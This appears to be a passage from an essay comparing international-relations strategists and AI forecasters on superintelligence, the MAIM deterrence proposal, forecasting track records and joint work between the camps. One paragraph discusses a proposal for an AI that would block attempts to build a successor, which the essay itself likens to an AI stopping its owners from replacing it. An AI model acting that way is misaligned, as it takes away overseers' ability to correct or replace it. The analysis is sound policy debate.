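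Strategists have also made some poor predictions about AI, mostly when they went beyond strategy to forecast its abilities. In September 2025, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. That same month, Horowitz and Kahn took GPT-5's modest improvement as a reason for doubt. Even Weisiger, who declined to judge how likely AGI was, argued from the "unexpected basic failures of reasoning" in 2025's models that a military AGI would have blind spots an enemy could exploit. That may prove true, since OpenAI's agents did some very strange things in 2026, but it is still a prediction about AI, based on models that newer ones have surpassed.

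Mazarr's argument also depends heavily on a technical forecast that superintelligence will emerge in "a thousand incremental steps", probably over a longer period than some advocates expect. He was right that serious incidents would come soon. But if the November forecasts are right, many of these steps could happen in a single year, too quickly for governments to respond to each.

The record on state behaviour is much thinner. Dodge and Hochberg said in July 2026 that China strongly favoured AI arms control. Two months later Beijing dismissed American calls for a slowdown, though the American proposal would also have tightened export controls. Most of strategists' claims about superintelligence are conditional. Fearon predicts that superintelligence wouldn't enable a state to invade a nuclear-armed one, which nobody can test until somebody has a superintelligence. So neither the strategist's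 estimate of 0.05 nor the forecaster's estimate of 0.5 is backed by a track record.

Research on political forecasting suggests that training may help less than one would hope. For his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did worse than simple statistical rules, and specialists did little better on their own subject than well-informed people from other fields. Those who explained most things with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many. In later tournaments, Tetlock and colleagues found that some amateurs were consistently much better than others. These amateurs, the original superforecasters, tended to revise their estimates often and in small steps.

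So a professorship in international relations is weak evidence that someone can predict what Beijing will do. This limitation matters less for Fearon's case against a disarming strike, which doesn't depend on predicting China's next move. A reader can check his points about testing and countermeasures without trusting him, and a physicist or submariner could correct some of them.

AI forecasters can take some comfort from Todd's results, in which the people with the best records on world events did worst on AI. Superforecasters often start from how quickly things have changed before, which is usually sensible but failed here. Company leaders did well by betting on one big idea, that larger models would keep getting better, although Tetlock's research gives reason not to rely on forecasters who do that. But forecasts about one technology over 18 months are close to a single test, because anyone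 who assumed the faster trend of 2024 would continue got many questions right at once, and could get many wrong at once if it stopped.

Tetlock's experts also did worse the further ahead they looked, and most questions in the later tournaments closed within about a year. So forecasts about the next model are much more trustworthy than forecasts about world politics after superintelligence, no matter who makes them.

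### Who found which flaw in MAIM

Strategists and AI-policy researchers both criticised MAIM, so comparing their objections is another way to judge what training adds. The table lists some of the main objections and who published them. It can't show who thought of each one first, because several people may have had the same idea.

| Objection | Who made it | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Defying the threat may cost no more than obeying it | Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, March 2025 | Strategists |
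| Poor information could make states attack too soon | Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, March 2025; Arnold, August 2025 | Strategists and a political scientist |
| Developers can go back to a saved copy of a model | Abecassis, April 2025 | AI risk |
| AI research can approach full automation without crossing a clear line | Abecassis, April 2025 | AI risk |
| A threat to retaliate could deter the saboteur | Wildeford and Delaney, 2025 | AI policy |

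Their training seems to have helped RAND's strategists respond quickly. They replied within days and went straight to the logic of the threat, asking the old question of whether the other side would be better off giving in. Abecassis supplied the facts about how developers train models, which a Cold War historian probably wouldn't know.

But some critics drew on knowledge from outside their own profession. Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy, made one of the most traditional strategic arguments, using American nuclear doctrine as evidence. Abecassis tested MAIM against conditions for deterrence that Mazarr had helped set out, so an outsider could learn much of the method by reading. Arnold, a political scientist, relied on the technical fact that a better AI algorithm leaves nothing for a satellite to photograph.

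Delaney's IAPS review also has an idea that draws on both fields. A state close to superintelligence can't easily promise to leave its rivals alone, because nobody could hold it to the promise afterwards. Delaney suggests that the United States could write the promise into the rules that govern its AI's behaviour. The AI would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block attempts to build a successor without the same rule. A strategist would see the appeal of a binding promise more quickly than an AI researcher would, but Delaney doubts that Washington would accept this constraint. China would also have to trust that the training had worked, which AI researchers can't yet guarantee. AI researchers would be quicker than strategists to see the danger of an AI that stops its owners from replacing it, which is close to what people in AI safety fear most.

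### Attempts to work together

RAND's *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* is the most direct attempt to bring the camps together. Predd and colleagues, including Edward Geist, who wrote a book on AI and nuclear war, and Matt Chessen, who had reviewed a draft of *AI 2027*, try to turn polarised debates into work on concrete strategies that rival camps could share. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai translated the report into Chinese three weeks after it appeared. According to the Fudan summary, Predd and colleagues see the challenge as keeping humanity able to choose its own direction, and find that Washington and Beijing share an interest in "avoiding futures where their capacity for self-determination is foreclosed".

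This approach makes it less important to decide whose forecast is right, since whether superintelligence was two years away or 20, a country would want to keep its freedom to choose. Frelinger and Mueller likewise designed AGI Rideout to work "regardless of the course it takes". But a government still needs a forecast to decide how much to spend and how soon. Even in the scripted crises that Predd and colleagues ran at RAND, players disagreed about how much time they had.

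The collection by Kreps and colleagues included people from both communities, partly to strengthen ties between them, but they wrote separate chapters with separate definitions. Matthew Rendall, who studies international relations, went further by writing a single paper with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, philosophers who work on AI. Together they can therefore weigh loss of control alongside the older dangers of an arms race, a comparison Fearon's chapter leaves out.

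However, people who write a paper together usually agree about most of it beforehand, so collaboration between opponents would be more informative. Patel's conversation with the forecasters Kokotajlo and Erdil was a small example. The two forecasters agreed on more than Patel had expected, including that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. They traced much of their remaining disagreement to how likely they thought an intelligence explosion was before 2029.

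Fearon and Kokotajlo could try the same thing with dominance. Kokotajlo would describe a specific system, including how many researchers it could replace, how quickly it could design a weapon and which factories it would control. Fearon would say how China could protect its missiles against that system, and Kokotajlo would say which of those protections it could get around. Each would then estimate the chance that such a system arrives soon and the chance that it brings dominance. Even if their estimates of dominance were still ten times apart, they would know that they were both assessing the same system.
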